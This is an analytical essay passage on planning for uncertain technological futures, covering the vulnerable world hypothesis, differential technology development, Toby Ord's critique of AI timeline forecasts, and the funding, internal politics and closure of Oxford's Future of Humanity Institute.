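Suppose a good future would last T years and be equally valuable in each of them. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of its value. If the delay raises the probability of reaching that future by Δ, it is worth accepting whenever:

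d < Δ × T

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, a delay of up to 10 million years is worthwhile. If T is only a million years, the limit is 10,000 years. Nobody is proposing to delay a technology for that long, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate of T is 1,000 times too high. The number of people alive in each future year doesn't matter either, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. When one factor is larger than another by many orders of magnitude, rough estimates are enough to compare them.

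However, the size of the factors depends on moral assumptions. The figure of 10 million years depends on counting the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. Bostrom says utilitarians with "person-affecting" views, who don't count such lives in the same way, should accept only a modified version of his conclusion. About 0.75 percent of living people die each year. If the technology would prevent those deaths, and only people alive today counted, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a delay of only about 16 months. The two factors are then of similar size, so the planner again needs good probabilities.

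The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year, and the new technology would end those dangers. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the benefit of waiting. This is a crucial consideration for Bostrom's argument because it cuts the acceptable delay from 10 million years to ten.

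Choosing between a safe route and a fast route to the same future is fairly straightforward, because the size of that future affects both. But its exact size matters much more when people use it to justify acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, which raises the problem of fanaticism again.

### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

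If a dangerous technology arrives in year A and the defence against it in year B, people are exposed for B − A years. If both arrive twenty years later than expected, the exposure lasts just as long. With a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in each exposed year, a ten-year gap carries a total risk of about 18 percent. Bringing the defence forward by six years would reduce the gap to four years and the risk to about 8 percent, whatever the dates.

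Planners still need to know which technologies protect against which. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Dafoe and Sandberg, describe three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. Their leading example is low-emission energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power as substitutes for fossil fuels, and they could see that cheap solar panels would help without knowing what year warming would become dangerous. The example also shows that the method can be useful long after a harmful technology has spread.

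Critics can object that nobody foresees or controls the order of inventions well enough for this approach to work. Research on how viruses infect cells may help both vaccine designers and weapon makers. Methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably also make them easier to sell, which brings in money for more powerful systems. If one country slows its research, another may continue. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the approach requires people to anticipate effects and influence timing, but argue that both are sometimes possible.

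Clean energy is an unusually easy case, because the harm from fossil fuels is well understood and solar panels don't make coal more dangerous. AI is much harder, because a forecast of the order in which capabilities arrive can be just as wrong as a forecast of dates. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry decades before AI matched top performers in the Putnam mathematics competition, but the mathematics came first. The approach is most convincing for defences that would be useful almost regardless of which technologies come first, such as better detection of new diseases.

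### The vulnerable world hypothesis

There might be no adequate defence against some technologies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they require scarce materials and large facilities. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity.

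His hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries can't reliably solve global problems that require them to cooperate.
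- People's motives vary so much that at least a few would use a destructive technology.

Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true or say when the devastation would happen.

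If the hypothesis is true, a world that keeps inventing may need far stronger policing and global government. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that whoever controlled such a system could establish a permanent tyranny, which may itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Choosing between this danger and the one the surveillance is meant to prevent requires an estimate of each, which the hypothesis does not provide.

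The urn is also misleading in one respect, because inventions are not independent draws. People often develop defences against threats, and an earlier invention can make a later one less dangerous, which is an assumption behind differential technology development. No amount of waiting could refute the hypothesis, which is also true of the technological completion conjecture. It is more useful as a set of questions about a particular technology. A government considering a new method of making viruses can ask how much it costs, how much skill it requires, how many people the viruses could kill and whether a defence exists.

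### Scenarios and games

Another way to prepare without a date is to work through a situation in detail and look for mistakes in the plan. In February 2017 Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led a two-day workshop in Oxford on how people might misuse AI. Specialists briefed the participants on AI, cybersecurity and robotics. The participants then met in groups to discuss possible attacks, and afterwards considered defences.

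The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. They considered only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and sorted the threats into three domains:

- Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, including automated hacking and scams written for a particular victim.
- Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a finance ministry and detonates it when it recognises the minister.
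- Political security covers mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and convincing fake videos.

Much of their reasoning was about the cost of labour. A criminal who wants to deceive a particular person must spend time studying her, so he can send either a crude message to thousands of people or a convincing one to a few. If AI does the studying and writing, he can send thousands of convincing messages. This prediction doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI.

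By 2026, AI companies and security researchers had documented many digital misuses of AI, including personalised scams, fake voices and help with writing malicious software. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Political propagandists have also used AI widely, though it is harder to show that they changed many minds. The physical scenarios described by Brundage and colleagues look less accurate so far. Cheap drones have transformed warfare, but armies have used them far more than terrorists have used the kind of robots they imagined.

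The scenarios were right about several mechanisms, but their five-year horizon ended in 2023, before the most autonomous cyberattacks. Nobody can calculate a success rate for them, because they came without probabilities. They were meant to persuade researchers and governments to prepare, for example by treating AI research as something people could use for harm as well as good.

Avin later helped design Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The teams choose research and policies, and facilitators work out the consequences. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They report that races between teams were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last,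 that cybersecurity was critical, and that an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

These are the facilitators' impressions of a game whose designers chose the rules. If the rules reward being first, for example, players will race, so the results don't show how likely real governments are to race. The game can still show an official that her plan fails if another country steals an AI model, even when no one knows when such a theft might happen.

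The main danger of a vivid scenario is that people mistake it for a prediction. In *Broad timelines*, Ord expects this to happen to *AI 2027*. Its creators meant it as an illustration of an early case, but many news outlets reported it as a precise forecast. Ord fears that if 2027 passes without the events it describes, people will dismiss the wider concern about AI.

### Ord's list of errors

In July 2026 Ord discussed mistakes in forecasting AI with Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The written introduction, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists fourteen mistakes. In the interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says forecasters often treat AI research as if it were just programming or a long series of small improvements. If it also needs rare new ideas, even instantaneous programming might not bring powerful AI much closer.

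Several of the errors concern trends. People assume that spending and computing power will keep growing at the same rate, or extend a trend line without knowing what level would count as AGI. They also assume that the current test is the last one AI has to pass. Researchers once thought a machine that could master chess could also do everything else, and later made similar assumptions about Go and fluent language. Ord expects people to make the same mistake with mathematics. A system that could prove any theorem would still have to choose which of infinitely many statements were interesting, and it might be unable to invent a new branch of mathematics.

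Other errors come from assuming that an AI with one ability will have others. Ten years ago, Ord says, people would have expected an AI that could prove new theorems to be able to run a café as well. He compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who would still lack the experience to run Apple. Gaining that experience might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Forecasters also use the same word for different milestones, predict when AI could arrive instead of when it will, and are too impressed by answers that look good on the surface.

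People also misuse forecasts when they dismiss experts they disagree with, or remember a single year and forget the range around it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, gives an 80 percent range of nine months to 14 years. Ord's 80 percent range for transformative AI is about three years to more than 100, with a median of 2038.

Ord thinks "we don't know" is a better summary of AI timelines than any single year. But a minister who hears that might take it as permission to change nothing, because the experts haven't ruled out the date that suits her. Ord compares her to the mayor of a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or in more than ten. The mayor can't wait for certainty. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. In *Broad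 timelines*, Ord argues that the uncertainty about AI probably won't disappear until events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible.

### Regret and expected value

Ord also emphasises the error of choosing the plan one is least likely to regret. He thinks a new book would take about five years to have an effect, and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving first. He would feel awful if it arrived while the publisher was typesetting the manuscript. But a 20 percent chance of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only 20 percent, and one project may easily be several times as valuable as another.

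The table compares a quick project with a five-year project that would do three times as much good if there is time to finish it.

| Project | Value if AI arrives within five years | Value if AI arrives later | Expected value with a 20% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five-year | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

Ord tells 80,000 Hours that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding by whether one might end up feeling foolish. This slightly understates the role of regret in decision theory, since the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that minimises the largest possible regret. But Savage's rule also favours the five-year project here, because someone who chooses it loses 1 if AI comes early, whereas someone who chooses the quick project loses 2 if AI comes late. It is a mistake to consider only the regret of having chosen the five-year project when AI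 comes early.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with much of Ord's argument but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. He argues that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that early arrival would be more dangerous. He also puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at about 50 percent. If such automation would make the five-year project too late, the project's expected value in the table would fall to 1.5. If work done now were also three times as valuable because so few people are doing it, the quick project would be worth 3, twice as much as the five-year project.

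Ord accepts most of these points but says they apply to some people more than others. A safety researcher with a useful experiment to run should probably run it. Someone with a good chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 shouldn't abandon that career because AI might arrive first. Ord guesses that, of the plans that take five to ten years to produce results and look best when AI timing is ignored, about half would still be best once it is considered.

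His own examples of slow projects are encouraging. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. AI governance was little more than an idea when he met Dafoe about ten years ago, and it now employs hundreds of people. But these projects succeeded. A planner should also count the organisations that closed and the books that hardly anyone read, and multiply the value of success by the chance of achieving it.

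### Dividing the effort

A government or a large funder can pay for plans for different dates instead of choosing one, and individuals can specialise. The best way to divide the money depends on what it can achieve in each case as well as on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives early, that preparations for each case help only in that case, and that quadrupling the money spent on either doubles the benefit. If preparations for both cases are equally effective, the best share for early arrival is about 6 percent. If preparations for early arrival do twice as much good per dollar at the same level of spending, as Greenblatt's arguments might suggest, the share rises to 20 percent. If they do four times as much good, it rises to half.

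Plans for early arrival have to work with the present governments, companies and technology, but plans for late arrival shouldn't assume these will stay the same. Nine years ago researchers had only just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2035, Ord notes, export controls may have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry, mass unemployment may have made restrictions on AI popular, and governments may have replaced companies as the leading developers. Groundwork for an international treaty could be useless for five years and then become extremely valuable.

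Ord thinks most governments do too little about early arrival, while people who specialise in AI safety may do too little about late arrival. Expert opinion also changes faster than either group can build anything. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says he recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect AGI later, but opinion began to shift back before he published it. A funder who moved all her money after each change could never finish a five-year project.

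## How funding, staffing and the university shaped the research

Researchers at FHI worked on contracts of two or three years, though they were studying the coming centuries. The institute opened with enough money for three years and lasted almost 19. What its researchers worked on depended partly on who funded the institute and whom Oxford would let it hire.

### Who paid for what

The table gives some of the largest sums that Sandberg lists in his history of the institute.

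| Period | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3 million | Starting and running FHI |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2 million | The programme on future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million | Research on insurers' risk models |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million | Various |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | Reserves and new staff |
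| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3 million | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million, and the Martin School gave roughly 60 percent of it. The table leaves out some large research grants, including $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and €2 million from the European Research Council for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty.

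In the early years, money was so short that FHI took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff wrote what the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more. Sandberg quotes an early complaint that without enough private donations, "we have to chase academic funding pots". The writer feared that donors would hold the less relevant work against FHI and refuse to give the money that would have made it unnecessary.

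The insurance research also began with its funder, Amlin, which asked FHI whether shared risk models could endanger the whole industry. Sandberg considers the answers useful but admits that the subject was not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it to another Oxford institute.

FHI became interested in AI before most of the money arrived, so donors didn't create that interest. Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence* in 2009, and in 2011 FHI held its first AI conference and hired its first technical AI safety researcher. The large grants came only after the book's success in 2014, and they paid for far more AI research than the institute could have afforded before.

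When Open Philanthropy made its first large grant, the Future of Humanity Institute said the money would let it hire more flexibly, because it would depend less on large academic grants. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected FHI to use the grant mainly to build reserves and hire new staff. The second grant, of up to £4.5 million a year for three years, was roughly 12 times FHI's average yearly income from the sources in the first four rows of the table. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the second grant as the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

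Open Philanthropy named the subjects this funding would support and made part of the money conditional on successful hiring, so Sandberg's description of it as unrestricted is only roughly true. Much of the grant went unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the Faculty's limited capacity to handle appointments and, later, to its hiring freezes.

FHI had replaced several demanding funders with one, Open Philanthropy, that already agreed with it about what mattered most. This gave its researchers more freedom but removed some outside checks. Amlin had wanted a method insurers could use, and academic funders had wanted papers referees would accept. Meeting those demands took time, but it meant that people who didn't share FHI's outlook examined the results.

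Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, also employed Muehlhauser, Roodman and Karnofsky, who studied whether long-range forecasts can be trusted. Much of the evidence on this kind of research therefore came from an organisation that was also funding it. That is a reason to want similar studies from people with other employers, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong, and Muehlhauser's findings about past forecasts were not flattering.

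### Short contracts and few meetings

According to Sandberg, it was practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 percent of them. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people. It also tended to attract those who cared more about the research than about a secure career.

The policy was awkward for an institute that made long-range forecasts. Someone who made a ten-year forecast on arriving and left after three years would be gone for seven years before anyone could check it. An institute with such high turnover needs a public record of its forecasts and someone whose job is to score them. Sandberg concludes that stable, long-term funding is more valuable than a large sum, though FHI gave most of its staff little stability.

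Researchers had no teaching duties and few planning meetings. Most meetings were about ideas and were often informal. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted to give his staff "the smallest possible number of distractions". This freedom suits a subject without established methods, because a researcher can spend months finding out whether a question has an answer. The arrangement worked less well as the institute grew. At its peak FHI had around 40 staff, and Sandberg thinks it needed more structure by then.

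FHI also paid little attention to credentials and academic fashion, so its researchers could work on existential risk years before most universities took the subject seriously. In the early years they still had to publish in ways that other academics would recognise, and the tiny group produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. The pressure to publish in traditional ways later declined, and the work received less criticism from referees. Referees can miss problems, as they seem to have done with the paper on the anthropic shadow, but publishing in a journal at least gives critics a paper to respond to.

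Unpublished documents receive no public criticism. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes a 2019 session in which FHI staff brainstormed what might destroy the institute, put their ideas in a shared document and voted on them. Many people suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Another suggestion was that too much of FHI's research would end up in private documents and have little wider effect. It received 10 votes, compared with 15 for the most popular suggestion. The list itself stayed private. The hiring freeze it predicted began about a year later, but the forecast did not prevent the institute's closure.

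Once other people had taken up a subject, FHI usually moved on to something else. Its work on human enhancement began to wind down around 2010, for example, and Frey and Osborne's research on jobs continued in other Oxford programmes. This allowed a small group to start several fields, but it carried the risk that the people who made the first forecasts would lose interest in correcting them. Some did stay involved. Frey and Osborne reconsidered their estimates after ten years, and many of the people who had helped plan brain emulation in 2007 returned for the workshop in 2023.

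### The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but most of its staff were not philosophers, and it eventually grew larger than the Faculty. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

FHI constantly had trouble hiring. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose main discipline was not philosophy, a serious handicap for an institute studying technology. The rules also favoured candidates with conventional academic careers, which he says in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

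Staff found the administration very slow. Sandberg reports that after both the funder and the University had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. The delays could affect forecasting directly. In 2020 Jan Kulveit led a project at FHI that forecast the spread of COVID-19. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for forecasts covering the whole world, but the expansion never happened. According to Ough, the University would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to use it to hire outside software engineers.

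The University had complaints of its own. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the approved email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the bill. These are small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to manage FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty.

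In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The restrictions seem to have had exceptions, since the Faculty sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiations and Open Philanthropy lists a $3.1 million grant for FHI's research scholars in 2021. But they still shrank the institute. The AI governance programme, by then FHI's largest team, left the University in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

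Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for research scholars, resigned in August 2021. Ough, who has seen the resignation letter, reports that Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University. Someone passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom thought it well-meaning but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

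FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the University's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff said this annoyed Oxford. They discussed several other options, including appointing a separate chief executive, moving to the Faculty of Physics and leaving the University. None of these happened, partly because many staff valued their connection with Oxford. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

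In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to make it public. In the email he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and spelled out a racial slur. He apologised and said that he completely repudiated the email. He also said in the apology that whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

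The University suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Later that year, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024.

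### Why FHI closed

The University's public statements give no specific reason for closing FHI. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the closure was a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). The University told Ough only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. Bostrom says the University told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

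| Suggested cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The University could not manage FHI's administration | Bostrom's report of what it told him | The University has not given this reason in public |
| FHI neglected its relations with the Faculty | Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh all criticise FHI for this | It may explain the hostility without explaining the final decision |
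| The Faculty wanted to throttle FHI | Every former staff member Ough interviewed for his article believed this of the freezes | Nobody from the Faculty has confirmed it |
| The 1996 email | The Faculty's final decision came within a year of its publication | The freezes began more than two years before it, and Bostrom says the University denied any connection |

People who worked at FHI and admired it have said that it managed its relationship with the Faculty badly, which makes this the best-supported criticism. In his list of FHI's failures, Sandberg writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics". The evidence that the Faculty set out to destroy FHI is much weaker, because it comes almost entirely from one side of the dispute and the chair of the Faculty declined to speak to Ough.

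The freezes came before the email scandal, so it cannot explain them. It may have made FHI harder to defend in 2023, whatever the University told Bostrom. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022 could have had a similar effect, because he had been the most famous donor in the effective altruism movement and some FHI staff had visited his circle in the Bahamas. No evidence shows that either scandal was decisive.

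The Global Priorities Institute, in the same Faculty, also studied large questions about humanity's future and was still open after FHI had closed. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. The fact that it outlasted FHI is weak evidence against the idea that the Faculty simply objected to the subject.

### A small group with similar views

The most important outside criticism of FHI's field concerns the people in it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm, for instance if people took exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom's sketch of a world in which everyone wears a camera illustrates how far such measures might go.

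In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". They say it rests on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist values that most people don't share. Transhumanists favour using technology to change human beings radically.

FHI's history supports the charge that the group was narrow. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, and lived in the same house for a time. Ord helped found effective altruism, and from 2021 FHI shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The University's rules may also have narrowed the group, if Sandberg is right that they kept out people with unconventional careers.

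Cremer and Kemp add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk. The backgrounds of FHI's donors give this claim some support. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Musk, another donor, co-founded a leading AI company.

A donor can influence a field without telling anyone what to conclude. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers worry most about AI, and a donor who shares their concern funds 15 of them and 5 of the other 80. Then 75 percent of the funded researchers will worry most about AI, though nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the funded researchers would mostly measure the donor's choices.

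Some scholars have also feared more direct pressure. After their paper appeared, Cremer and Kemp said that some senior scholars had worried that criticism of this kind would cost them Open Philanthropy's support. Cremer and Kemp did not find the scholars' reasons convincing, and Cremer said her own experience with the funder suggested the opposite. Even a mistaken fear could keep people quiet. Still, the field gave jobs to two of its sharpest critics. FHI had employed Cremer, and Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to start.

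Cremer later told Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality. She also thinks researchers should study the companies, institutions and incentives that produce many different risks. Ough's example is factory farming, which makes new diseases more likely. FHI usually replied that looking for such underlying causes is valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute. That reasonably explains what FHI could do, but it is a weak defence of the whole field, which is now much larger.

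Seth Baum, who works at another institute that studies catastrophic risks, gave Ough a more favourable view of FHI. He thinks its years of research compare well with the remarks of famous scientists who comment on humanity's future without studying it in depth. But he considers FHI's picture of a single AI system taking over the world outdated, because people now seem to be building many systems. He accepts that it may still prove right.

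I find Cremer and Kemp most convincing on questions of value. Whether a future without space settlement would be a catastrophe depends on what people want, and a few dozen researchers in Oxford can't answer that for everyone. It is less clear that a more representative group would estimate probabilities better. Estimates of extinction risk depend a good deal on who is asked, as the 2022 tournament showed, but the superforecasters in that tournament, who came from outside the field, did worse than the experts at predicting AI progress.

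### Where the work continues

Several organisations now do parts of what FHI did. The table compares five of them.

| Organisation | Independence | Main subject | How far ahead it mostly looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Nonprofit, outside Oxford University since 2021 | Policy on advanced AI | Years |
| AI Governance Initiative | Part of the Oxford Martin School | Policy on advanced AI | Years |
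| Forethought | Nonprofit in Oxford, outside the University | The transition to superintelligent AI | Years to decades, and the lasting effects |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Nonprofit | Forecasting methods and expert panels | Months to 2100 |
| Mimir Center | Research institute in Stockholm | Long-term futures | Centuries and longer |

Former FHI staff work at several of them. Ord has worked at the Oxford Martin School and Forethought, where his colleagues include the philosopher William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, whose range is closest to FHI's. When Ough wrote about him in 2025, Sandberg was preparing to publish *Grand Futures*, a very long book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve.

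The nonprofits can hire engineers or accept a grant without a philosophy faculty's approval, but they lack the protection a university provides when a subject goes out of fashion and donors leave. The AI Governance Initiative keeps that protection and is based at the same school that funded FHI's first years.

Their independence from one another is more doubtful. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, as it was of FHI. If one donor supports most of a field, a mistake in that donor's priorities can affect many organisations, much as a flaw in a widely used hurricane model can affect many insurers.

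The subjects have changed too. Most of these bodies concentrate on AI, and those that advise governments have to deal with systems that already exist or soon will. Their forecasts are therefore easier to check than FHI's were, but fewer people are left to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet, which was FHI's original role in the Martin School.

Many other former staff went to AI companies, government agencies and think tanks. Jan Leike, for example, helped develop a widely used method of training AI systems on human feedback, then led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Researchers at AI companies can see unreleased systems and experimental results, evidence that nobody at FHI had when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*. But their employers gain or lose money depending on what people believe about the future of AI.
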